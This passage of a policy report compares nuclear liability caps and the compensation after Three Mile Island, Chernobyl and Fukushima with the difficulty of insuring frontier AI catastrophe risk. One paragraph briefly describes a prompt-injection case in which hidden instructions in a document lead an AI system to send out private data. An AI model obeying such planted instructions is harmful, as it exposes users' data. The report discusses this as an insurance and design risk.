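There is a fairly strong case that the subsidy is small if the engineers' accident probabilities are roughly right. Heyes and Liston-Heyes found that the Canadian cap usually shifted less than one Canadian cent of expected damage per kilowatt-hour onto the public. For comparison, they cite a study that put the uncompensated harm from Ontario's existing coal plants at 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, even with exhaust-cleaning equipment. A reactor produces so much electricity that even a subsidy of several million dollars a year barely affects the price of its power.

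Heyes came to distrust the calculation. He wrote in *Regulation* that his method assumes someone at the insurance company knows the true odds and sets the premium accordingly. He thought no such person existed, and called the situation "symmetric ignorance". He did not believe his estimate was closer to the truth than the one he had corrected.

His alternative was a guess of between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. This range deserves little weight. He gives no calculation for it, and its lower end is about seventeen times his published figure for the $7 billion limit, which was $2.3 million a year, or about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the same article, he says that his earlier work implied a subsidy of 2 to 3 cents. But his objection to the method still holds, because there have been too few catastrophic reactor accidents to check the part of the curve that determines the answer.

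The average annual subsidy can also be small even when an accident would cause its victims very large losses. In the CBO's scenario, the subsidy averages $600,000 a year, but victims would have about $490 billion of damage above the cap.

### What is missing for AI

Estimating a frontier developer's subsidy in the same way would require the price of a known layer of catastrophe insurance. That price is still available for nuclear plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a single-reactor site paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for $500 million of cover. Frontier AI has no comparable public price. A reported total such as OpenAI's $300 million of cover would not be enough without the premium and the terms, because misreading the terms of one nuclear policy changed the estimated subsidy by a factor of up to ten.

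The probability of a catastrophe is also unknown. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps, valves and operators will fail together, but there is no accepted way to estimate how often an AI model will help someone make a weapon or will itself attack a power grid. In the invented example, raising the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would raise the value of the cap from $45 million to $4.5 billion a year. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is an increase from 0.09 percent of revenue to 9 percent.

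There is also no agreed worst case for AI, or agreed curve showing how likely smaller accidents are. The curve that Heyes and Liston-Heyes used came from models in which a serious accident follows a series of independent failures. Failures among the many users of one AI model would not be independent, so that curve may not suit AI. Nuclear risk is estimated per reactor-year, but there is no settled unit for AI. Risk could be estimated per developer, per model or per copy in use, and a single model's risk might change whenever its users found a new use for it.

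The formula uses the value of the developer's assets after the disaster, which is also uncertain because the company's valuation would probably have collapsed. If the invented developer's assets fell from $500 billion to $100 billion, the cap would save it $50 million a year instead of $450 million. If they fell below $50 billion, the cap would save it nothing.

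## How did nuclear liability regimes perform after real accidents?

Any estimate of a liability cap's value depends on guesses about who would pay after a disaster. Three reactor accidents provide some evidence. Three Mile Island (1979) happened under a capped regime, Chernobyl (1986) outside any liability regime, and Fukushima (2011) under a law that set no limit on the operator's liability.

### Three Mile Island: fast payments, slow lawsuits

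On March 28, 1979, a cooling pump stopped at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open, and the reactor lost enough water to uncover its core. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Nearly 200,000 people left, according to *The Price-Anderson Act and the Three Mile Island Accident* (2013), a presentation by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

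Representatives of the insurance pools reached Harrisburg the day after the accident and opened an office on March 31. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, records that they had advanced money to 2,400 people by April 2. They eventually paid 3,170 claimants about $1.2 million in evacuation claims, although nobody had ordered an evacuation. The insurers asked families to return unspent money, and according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, several thousand dollars came back.

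Channeling helped make this possible. The plant's policy covered anyone who might be liable, so the insurers could pay without first deciding whether the owner, the reactor's maker or a contractor was at fault. It also helped that the claims were small compared with the $140 million of primary insurance.

Businesses and residents within 25 miles of Three Mile Island filed a class action within weeks of the accident. In September 1981 the insurers settled the economic claims for $20 million and put another $5 million into a public health fund. Most businesses received two weeks of gross profits. In 1983 a further $2.35 million went to 10,993 people for evacuation costs and lost wages, or about $214 each. Claimants could prove losses of this kind with receipts and payroll records.

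Illness was much harder to prove. In 1985 the insurers paid $14.25 million to 280 people who claimed bodily injury or emotional distress, but these settlements did not establish that radiation had hurt anyone. One five-year-old boy received $1,095,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million*. More than 2,000 other claims continued in court. Congress's 1988 amendments retroactively gave the plaintiffs a federal claim, and an appeals court ruled that they could seek punitive damages, as ELR's *In re TMI* (1995) reports. But they still had to show that they had received enough radiation to make them ill. The trial judge found that they could not and dismissed the claims in 1996. The last appeal failed in December 2002, more than 23 years after the accident, according to The Vindicator's *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is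 over, lawyers say*.

The people who settled in 1985 received about $51,000 each on average, and those whose claims the judge dismissed received nothing, though neither group had proved that the accident caused its injuries. The waivers in the Price-Anderson Act never applied, because the NRC declined to classify the accident as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. If they had applied, victims would not have had to prove fault, but they would still have had to prove causation.

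The insurers spent about $71 million in all. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this sum as damage payments, but Winston & Strawn's breakdown shows that $29 million of it was legal expenses. Residents, businesses, local governments and health studies received about $42 million.

The largest loss at Three Mile Island was on the site, where the cleanup cost $975 million and liability insurance did not cover it. Property insurance paid $300 million, electricity customers paid about $125 million, and most of the rest came from the owner's shareholders. The owner, General Public Utilities, sued the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, for $4 billion and settled for rebates of up to $37 million on future purchases, less than 1 percent of the claim, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983). Price-Anderson protects a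 supplier from having to pay the public, but not from a lawsuit by its own customer over a ruined plant.

The accident led the NRC to require insurance for on-site damage and the industry to set up a body to inspect its own plants. It also led Congress, in 1988, to enlarge the retrospective premiums and extend the new federal claim to the costs of precautionary evacuations.

Since 1957, no nuclear accident in the United States has caused public damage above the first layer of insurance. Reactor owners have therefore never paid a retrospective premium for an accident, no court has divided a capped sum among victims, and Congress has never had to vote on compensation above the cap. Insurers paid $71 million after Three Mile Island, under a system that now provides up to $16.3 billion.

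### Chernobyl: no one for foreign victims to sue

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet state owned the plant and had no liability insurance for it. It had joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, so foreign victims, such as Swedish reindeer herders and Welsh sheep farmers, had no treaty claim against the operator. They could have sued in a Soviet court or asked their own governments to claim against the Soviet Union under general international law. Britain and Sweden reserved the right to bring such claims, but no government did, and the Soviet Union paid foreign victims nothing.

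Other governments compensated their own citizens instead. West Germany paid farmers whose vegetables and milk had become unsaleable. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from contaminated hills and compensated the farmers. It did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

The Soviet state moved about 116,000 people away from Chernobyl in 1986 and found them housing. When the country broke up in 1991, most of the continuing cost passed to Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three governments, reported in 2005 that spending on the accident took up more than 22 percent of Belarus's national budget in 1991 and about 6 percent in 2002. Belarus spent more than $13 billion in total from 1991 to 2003. It put its losses over thirty years at $235 billion, but that figure includes forgone production, and a government seeking foreign aid had reason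 to estimate high. Foreign taxpayers also helped pay for a steel shelter over the reactor, through a fund to which more than 40 countries contributed.

The treaty reforms that followed dealt with the legal gaps:

- A 1988 protocol linked the Paris and Vienna conventions, so that victims in a member state of one could claim against an operator in a member state of the other.
- A 1997 protocol raised the minimum liability limit under the Vienna Convention from $5 million, in 1963 gold dollars, to 300 million special drawing rights, or roughly $400 million. It also gave victims thirty years instead of ten to claim for injury or death.
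- A separate 1997 convention created an international fund to which member states contribute after an accident. It took effect in 2015.
- A 2004 protocol raised the Paris limits, but took effect only in 2022, nearly 36 years after Chernobyl.

Even if the Soviet Union had belonged to the strengthened Vienna Convention, its new minimum liability would have covered less than 1 percent of Belarus's estimated losses. The reforms would have given foreign victims the court and defendant they lacked in 1986, but not nearly enough money. A country can also stay outside the treaties, as the Soviet Union did.

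### Fukushima: unlimited liability and public money

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan's 1961 compensation law made the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without limit and without proof of fault. The law exempts operators from liability for damage caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster. TEPCO might have relied on this exemption after the magnitude 9.0 earthquake, but the government took the view that it did not apply. TEPCO needed government help to survive, and in May 2011 it accepted aid on the condition that it set no ceiling on compensation.

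The law required financial security of ¥120 billion for the plant. Private nuclear insurance in Japan excludes earthquakes and tsunamis, so TEPCO covered those risks through an indemnity contract with the government. It eventually received ¥188.9 billion, more than the required amount, because a second contract covered the neighboring Fukushima Daini plant.

TEPCO began provisional payments about six weeks after the accident, starting with ¥1 million for each evacuated household. Full claims opened that autumn, with an application form about 60 pages long. By April 2025 the company had received more than 3.9 million applications, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). Payments averaged about ¥3.1 million per case for individual claims in the main category and about ¥225,000 for claims from areas where people left voluntarily.

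Japan's Board of Audit, which checks public spending, reported on the cost in November 2026, as covered in the Japanese news report *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (日本時事新聞, 2026). By March 2026 TEPCO had paid ¥11.68 trillion, with ¥7.94 trillion going to victims and ¥3.74 trillion to decontamination and the storage of contaminated soil. The ¥188.9 billion of security covered 1.6 percent of that total. TEPCO now expects to pay ¥13.76 trillion in total, up from a 2021 estimate of ¥12.32 trillion, and the auditors expect further increases. Decommissioning the reactors will cost at least another ¥5.83 trillion.

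TEPCO could not have paid these sums itself. The day before the accident, its market value was about ¥3.4 trillion. In 2011 the Japanese parliament created a public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, to supply the money. TEPCO applies to the corporation for compensation funds. The corporation cashes in special government bonds and gives TEPCO the money as a grant, so no matching loan appears in TEPCO's accounts. By late summer 2026, TEPCO was on its 172nd application (TEPCO, 2026). In 2012 the corporation also bought a majority of TEPCO's voting shares for ¥1 trillion.

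The government intends to recover the compensation money, and the corporation collects it from several sources. All nuclear companies contribute a total of ¥194.6 billion a year, including ¥67.5 billion from TEPCO. TEPCO also owes an additional contribution that depends on its finances. It owed nothing extra for fiscal 2022, when it made a loss, but owed ¥230 billion for fiscal 2023 and ¥40 billion for fiscal 2025. The corporation also receives some public money for soil storage and plans to sell its TEPCO shares. The other companies' contributions resemble America's retrospective premiums, except that Japan imposed them after the accident.

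The auditors found that contributions up to fiscal 2024 had returned ¥3.58 trillion to the treasury and that ¥7.92 trillion was still outstanding. They calculated that recovery of the full ¥15.4 trillion the government has made available would end in fiscal 2050 if TEPCO's extra contributions and the share sale both meet their targets. The target for the share sale assumes an average price of ¥1,500, but the shares averaged ¥614.9 in fiscal 2025. At that price, and with TEPCO's extra contribution staying at ¥40 billion a year, recovery would take until fiscal 2065.

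TEPCO's contributions would be ¥5.1 trillion in the first case and ¥5.6 trillion in the second, or a little over a third of the total. The auditors' other scenarios show an odd incentive for TEPCO to pay slowly. If the share sale meets its target but TEPCO keeps paying only ¥40 billion extra a year, recovery ends in fiscal 2054 and TEPCO pays about ¥600 billion less overall. The other companies keep making their annual contributions during the added years, so part of the cost shifts to them and, eventually, probably to their customers.

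Taxpayers also pay the interest, because the government finances the bonds with one-year bank loans and pays the interest on them from its general budget. This cost almost nothing while Japanese rates were at or near zero, and the total from fiscal 2011 to fiscal 2025 was only ¥50.8 billion. The auditors estimate that interest would be ¥101.9 billion a year at the March 2026 average rate of about 1.3 percent. Their recovery dates exclude this interest, so the public will lose money even if all the principal is repaid.

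### Who else could be held responsible in Japan

Under strict liability, victims did not have to prove that TEPCO should have foreseen the tsunami. In September 2026, the Osaka District Court held TEPCO liable regardless of negligence, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). Claims against the government and TEPCO's directors required proof of fault and have mostly failed.

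Evacuees argued that the government should have forced TEPCO to prepare for a large tsunami. Several lower courts agreed, but in June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable. It reasoned that the accident might well have happened even if regulators had ordered stronger defenses, because the tsunami was larger than experts had predicted. Other courts have followed this ruling. The Tokyo High Court dropped an earlier finding against the government and cut the total award from ¥59 million to ¥23.5 million, shared among 44 of the 47 plaintiffs, according to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more group lawsuits, as *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, a review on Nippon.com, reports.

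The awards against TEPCO in these suits are small. The Osaka plaintiffs asked for ¥2.9 billion and received about ¥90 million, shared among 103 people. In October 2026 the Tokyo District Court awarded about ¥63 million to 212 people, or roughly ¥300,000 each, and again rejected the claim against the government (Caixin, *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手*, 2026). Courts generally deduct what TEPCO has already paid, so these sums understate the plaintiffs' total compensation.

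The lawsuits also benefited people who never sued. Most claims follow guidelines from a government committee, which widened them on mental distress in December 2022, after several group judgments became final. TEPCO then estimated that it owed about 1.48 million people another ¥385 billion, and by March 2026 it had paid about 90 percent of that. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, puts the number of people who had joined the suits at just over 12,000. The central claims process paid far more people than the courts could have, but litigation was needed to correct its terms.

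TEPCO's shareholders brought the largest claim. They sued former executives on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to TEPCO, not directly to victims. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay ¥13.3 trillion. It cleared a fifth, a former director of the plant, according to Fortune (2022). No individual could pay a quarter of that sum, but the judgment suggested that directors might lose everything they owned if they ignored a warning.

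The Tokyo High Court removed that threat on June 6, 2025. It held that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). A 2002 government assessment had warned of large earthquakes off the coast, but the court did not consider it pressing enough to require immediate safety work. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to an Associated Press report republished by MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

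After the Fukushima accident, channeling protected the companies that had supplied the reactors. About 4,000 people sued General Electric, Hitachi and Toshiba in Tokyo in 2014, and the court dismissed the case in 2016 because Japan's 1961 liability law makes the operator exclusively liable. American sailors who had helped with disaster relief sued General Electric in California, and in 2020 a federal appeals court applied the Japanese rule and upheld the dismissal. The suppliers paid victims nothing, and no court decided whether the reactors' design had contributed to the accident.

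Japan has made only modest changes to its liability law since the Fukushima accident, despite the scale of the compensation. It joined the international fund convention in 2015, and a 2018 amendment required operators to plan for claims and made government loans available for early payments. The amendment left the required security at ¥120 billion, about 1 percent of what TEPCO has paid.

### What three accidents can show

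| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable party | The plant's owners, with one policy covering anyone else at fault | The Soviet state, with no treaty in force for it | TEPCO alone, without limit |
| Cover in place | $140 million of primary insurance, under a $560 million cap | None | ¥120 billion for the plant |
| First payments | Within days | State relief for Soviet evacuees, nothing for foreigners | About six weeks |
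| Total paid | About $71 million, including $29 million in legal expenses | No reliable total; Belarus alone spent more than $13 billion by 2003 | ¥11.68 trillion by March 2026 |
| Who bore the excess | No excess | The Soviet state, its successors and foreign governments | The government at first, then TEPCO, other utilities, their customers and taxpayers |
| Main legal change | Larger pool and a single federal claim in 1988 | Linked treaties and higher limits | A public rescue body in 2011 |

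Channeling simplified claims in the two accidents where it applied. Victims knew whom to ask for money, and insurers or the operator could start paying before any court had assigned blame. But channeling was not the only reason payments came quickly. Claims against the insurers at Three Mile Island were well below their limit, and TEPCO had government financial support. Channeling also didn't settle causation, and disputes over it kept the Three Mile Island injury claims in court for more than two decades.

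The three major accidents offer only thin evidence that the largest losses fall on the public whether liability is capped or unlimited. Chernobyl had no liability regime to test, and liability for Three Mile Island never came near the cap. Only Fukushima combined a very large loss with a working liability law, and that law had no cap. No reactor accident has tested the American cap.

TEPCO's payments come to about $81 billion at the June 2025 exchange rate. The American system would provide at most $16.3 billion for one accident, so victims of an equally costly one would receive about a fifth of their losses unless Congress voted for more. American law might not compensate every loss that Japan chose to cover, but the shortfall would still be large.

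The public does not always pay for accidents. In 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, set off an uncontrolled chain reaction. Claims came to about ¥15 billion, some fifteen times the operator's insurance, and its parent company, Sumitomo Metal Mining, covered most of the difference. BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 is a more important counterexample because BP's loss was on the scale of Fukushima. American law would have capped BP's liability for damages at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP said it would not rely on the cap, and its costs eventually reached about $65 billion before tax relief. It could afford this because it had been worth about $180 billion before the spill.

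Unlimited liability can make a company pay in full for a very large accident only if the company is worth more than the damage. When the damage is larger, as it was for TEPCO, the government decides how to divide the remainder among taxpayers, customers, competitors and victims, whatever the liability law says. This conclusion depends less on the small number of accidents than one without the condition would, because no court can collect more than a company has.

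Japan could plan to recover its money over several decades because TEPCO stayed in business. People in Tokyo still needed electricity, and the company still owned the power lines. A frontier developer might not be able to repay a rescue this way. Its customers could move to a rival's model within days, and a government might order it to shut down the model that earned most of its revenue. A rescue like TEPCO's would then have to rely much more on taxpayers and the other developers.

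## Can the risk be priced without a history of losses?

An insurer has to set its price in advance, whereas Japan's government could see the damage at Fukushima before it decided who should pay. For a new technology, the insurer also has no past claims to work from. Insurers still priced reactors in 1956, when they offered about $60 million of cover per site before any large commercial plant in the United States had started up. They relied on judgment and kept the limit low in case they were wrong.

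### A worst case without odds

The government began by estimating how bad an accident could be. The AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740) in 1957, while Congress was considering the Price-Anderson bill. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory imagined a reactor that lost its cooling water and then its emergency cooling and containment. The accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds an estimate of 43,000 injuries and reports that a 1965 update raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage.

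The AEC polled experts and described such an accident as extremely unlikely, but nobody calculated a probability. An insurer could not have set a premium from that description. Expected claims on $7 billion of cover would be $700,000 a year if the accident had a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of happening, but only $700 a year if the chance were 1 in 10 million.

The Joint Committee had picked a round $500 million for the federal indemnity before WASH-740 appeared, so Congress did not base the liability cap on that study. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, says the aim was a sum the government could pay without disturbing its budget. Adding the $60 million of private insurance brought the cap to $560 million, or 8 percent of the worst case in WASH-740.

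### Counting the ways a reactor could fail

There was no full estimate of the odds until 1975, when the government released the Reactor Safety Study, directed by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. The NRC describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do.

Rasmussen's team had too few accidents to count, so they worked from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. They listed events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and traced what else would have to fail before radioactive material escaped. For each safety system they drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of broken equipment and human error that could disable it. If a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and emergency cooling fails 1 in 100 times it is needed, the core would melt by this route once in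 100,000 reactor-years. Adding the frequencies of all such routes gives the total frequency of core melts.

The team estimated a total of about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years and expected most melts to cause no early deaths. The worst accident would cause 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion in property damage, but they put its odds at about one in a billion per reactor per year. In its summary, the NRC wrote that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people.

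This method tends to make reactors look safer than they are. The total leaves out any route to disaster that the analysts overlook, and as Wood points out, nobody can be sure that the list is complete. Multiplying the rates also assumes that the failures are independent. If the same earthquake can burst the pipe and wreck the emergency pumps, the cooling will fail far more often than 1 time in 100 when the pipe bursts. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, made rough corrections that raised the results about sixtyfold.

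### Did insurers judge the odds better?

Insurers seemed to expect many more accidents than engineers did. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout, who works for an AI insurer, reports that a 1981 study of premiums put the insurers' estimate at about one serious incident in 400 reactor-years. He compares this with the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000 and cites a 1992 NRC study as evidence that the insurers were more accurate.

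The price depends heavily on which figure is used. Suppose any serious accident would use up a $60 million policy. The pure premium, which pays for expected claims but not expenses or profit, would be $150,000 a year at the insurers' rate and $3,000 at the engineers' rate.

The two figures describe different events, although Trout treats both as frequencies of core damage. In the 1981 study, *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues were working out how to insure the cost of closing a reactor early. They examined four insurance programs, which covered claims by the public, damage to the plant, or the cost of buying replacement electricity. For each program, they took the part of the annual premium available to pay large claims and divided it by the size of a large claim. For example, a $1 million premium for $300 million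 of property cover left about $525,000 for the largest losses, or 1/571 of the cover.

Their rates ran from 1 in 571 to 1 in 140, including whatever insurers charged for profit and for bearing risk. None of these rates is the frequency of a core melt, because insurers could also face large claims without one. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did not melt the core, but it stopped one reactor for 72 weeks, which would have been a large claim for replacement electricity.

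The premiums also dated from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, had run for 517 reactor-years with one serious accident. Insurers who charged as if a serious accident happened every 400 reactor-years or so may only have been reacting to Three Mile Island.

An earlier calculation is better evidence because it predates the accident. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, then Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, analyzed liability premiums for a licensing hearing on Three Mile Island itself. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first million dollars of cover on a typical reactor and $1,000 per million for cover above $40 million. Denenberg assumed that 58 percent of the premium was available for claims, which implied odds of 1 in 53 for the first million and 1 in 1,700 for the top layer.

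Wood compared the accident odds implied by these premiums with those implied by the Reactor Safety Study. For an accident causing $25 million of damage to the public, the value of the main Three Mile Island settlement, the premiums implied odds of about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year, while the study implied 1 in 33,000. The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500 reactor-years, so the insurers were wrong by a factor of two and the study by a factor of 66. If the study had been right, the chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years would have been only 1.5 percent.

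This is good evidence that insurers were closer on accidents of moderate size, but it is little evidence about catastrophes. The manager of the insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover, which was exactly the price of the top layer. Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 is therefore just that minimum price, after expenses, expressed as odds. Insurers would have charged the same if they had thought the odds were 1 in 100,000.

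The longer record so far is also somewhat closer to the engineers' figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years than to one in 400. Roughly 100 American reactors have been running for most of the time since 1981, which brings the total to about 5,000 reactor-years, still with only one core melt at a light-water reactor. A rate of 1 in 400 would have produced about twelve, while a rate of 1 in 20,000 would have given about a one in five chance of any. However, reactors became safer after 1979, partly because of the accident.

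Insurers have a mixed record with other new dangers, several of which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* covers. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of their premiums that year. Before September 11, 2001, insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers price dangers well once they have recognized them but fail badly on dangers they have not thought of. That seems fair, although cyber insurers also owed their good results to low coverage limits and many exclusions.

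### Why AI is harder to price

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the standard tests of whether a risk is insurable to six. These tests give very different results for a large reactor accident and for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

| Test | Reactor accident | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Mostly | Less so, because some would be deliberate attacks |
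| Insurers can estimate likelihood and size | Roughly, from engineering studies | Not yet |
| Losses are independent of one another | Largely | No, if many businesses use the same model |
| The largest loss has a limit | Yes, by policy and by law | Only by policy |
| Buyer and insurer can agree on a price | Yes, for $500 million | Only for smaller sums |
| The insured has little scope for carelessness or misconduct | Inspectors check | Insurers can check very little |

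The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, used a longer list of nine tests in 2025. According to CSIS, it found that generative AI failed three outright and had trouble meeting five more. One failed test concerned the size of the average claim, which insurers need to know to set a premium. An AI system that confidently states something false might cost its owner almost nothing or a fortune. A Canadian airline had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's mistake, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI summaries.

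Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few models as the only truly new problem. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses $1 million of cover each, and each business has a 1 percent chance of a total loss in a year. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, about 100 businesses will claim each year, and an insurer with $130 million could pay in nearly every year. If all the losses come from one fault in a shared model, there will be no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion of claims in the other. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs about 77 times as much money to cover the bad year.

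Channeling would remove much of this difficulty from a catastrophe regime, because only the developer's policy would have to pay. The insurers of the 10,000 businesses would face the problem only for harm outside the regime or for the businesses' own losses.

Insurers would still have to keep up with the technology. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an AI agent can complete without help doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent at the end of a one-year policy could handle tasks eight times as long as when the insurer set the price. A reactor changes little in a year, so insurers can learn from decades of operation, but claims involving older AI models may be a poor guide to the risks of current ones.

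Attackers make past claims even less useful, because a criminal who finds one route blocked will try another, whereas a worn pump fails at much the same rate however well the rest of the plant is protected. Leung and colleagues give the example of an AI system that can read private data, read material from strangers and send messages externally. A stranger can make it send out the private data by hiding instructions in a document it reads. Leung and colleagues think businesses should fix the design of such systems before insurers cover them.

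Developers could tell insurers more than they do about how their models performed in tests for dangerous capabilities and how often their safeguards fail. An insurer that cannot see those results may charge careful and reckless developers the same price, which gives careful developers less reason to buy cover. Underwriters, who decide what to insure and at what price, also have too little information about AI users. CSIS reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

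### What could replace a loss history

An insurer could start with a model of causes, as Rasmussen did. For a biological attack, it might estimate how many people would try to get help from an AI system, how often the safeguards would fail, and how often an attacker with that help would succeed. Multiplying the three gives an expected number of successful attacks. The model would have the weaknesses of the reactor study, and probably worse ones, because the reactor engineers had decades of records on pipes and pumps. Its main use would be to show which estimate affects the price most.

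Tests can supply one of those estimates. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use ordinary performance tests and red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, as a partial substitute for claims data. The number of trials limits how low a failure rate an insurer can establish. If a model refuses a dangerous request in all of 3,000 independent trials, an insurer can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million trials. Even then, the result holds only for requests like those tested, and a determined attacker will look for different ones.

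Near misses and small accidents can also help estimate the risk. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that accidents as costly as Three Mile Island are 30 times as frequent as accidents costing $1 billion. If that ratio is right, one Three Mile Island in 500 reactor-years implies a $1 billion accident about every 15,000 reactor-years. Nobody knows the equivalent ratio for AI. CSIS cites a count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55 percent in a year, but many more people were also using AI, and a rise in defamation by chatbots may not help predict attacks on power grids. Records of near misses of the same kind as the feared catastrophe, such as a model getting partway into a utility's control system during a test, would be far more useful, and developers hold most of them.

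The remaining option is to ask experts to estimate the risk, and one proposal would have the government set premiums this way. This would improve on the AEC's 1957 poll if the experts gave probabilities and ranges instead of calling an accident unlikely. But many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that would pay the premiums.

None of these methods would give a reliable absolute price for a catastrophe, but they could be good enough to rank developers by risk, which matters more for safety. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and adds a surcharge to the base premium where it finds weaknesses. Those surcharges are consistent with the NRC's own reports on the plants, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. An AI insurer could charge developers with weak safeguards more than other developers, even if the base premium was a guess.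 It could also refund part of the premium if the guess proved too high. American nuclear liability insurers had a refund program by 1981, as Chernick and colleagues note.

### The market in late 2026

Most AI cover is currently accidental. The insurance broker Aon says more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Insurers are starting to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 and is considering more for AI agents. More than 60 insurers applied this year to exclude AI, and state regulators have approved most of these requests, CSIS reports. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use"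 of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that the exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere. A small market in dedicated AI policies is growing, but coverage limits are low. Munich Re pays at most $50 million for errors by an AI model, and CSIS puts the limits of specialist policies generally at $25 million to $50 million.

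Frontier developers have more cover than that, though much less than they might need. OpenAI is reportedly covered for up to $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through subsidiaries, but this would add no outside money, so it would not help victims if the parent failed. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and has an interest in describing a shortage, but brokers report the same limits.

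Anthropic gives investors a similar warning in the registration statement for its planned share offering. The National Law Review quotes the statement as saying that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents because investors may sue over an omission, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But it does show that Anthropic doesn't expect insurance to pay for one.

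The price of larger policies also shows how unsure insurers are. Insurers who spoke to Trout thought a few companies might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. A single-reactor nuclear site pays about 0.2 percent. Trout expects that no one would sell a developer more than $500 million of cover.

Law professors Abraham and Sharkey think fears about AI's insurability are exaggerated, and they have a good case for everyday losses. A misread scan or an invented legal citation resembles the professional mistakes that insurers already cover, and claims will accumulate quickly. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers work together. But their forecast excludes societal-scale disasters, which they say will need special institutions, including government backstops.

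The nuclear record supports the pessimists on disasters of that size. Reactor insurers have had almost seventy years to collect data, their business has been profitable, and they now pass less of the risk to other insurers. Yet the most coverage they will sell for one site has barely grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Nearly all the additional money in the American system came from requiring reactor owners to promise to pay for one another's accidents.

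## Who would be the one liable party for an AI catastrophe?

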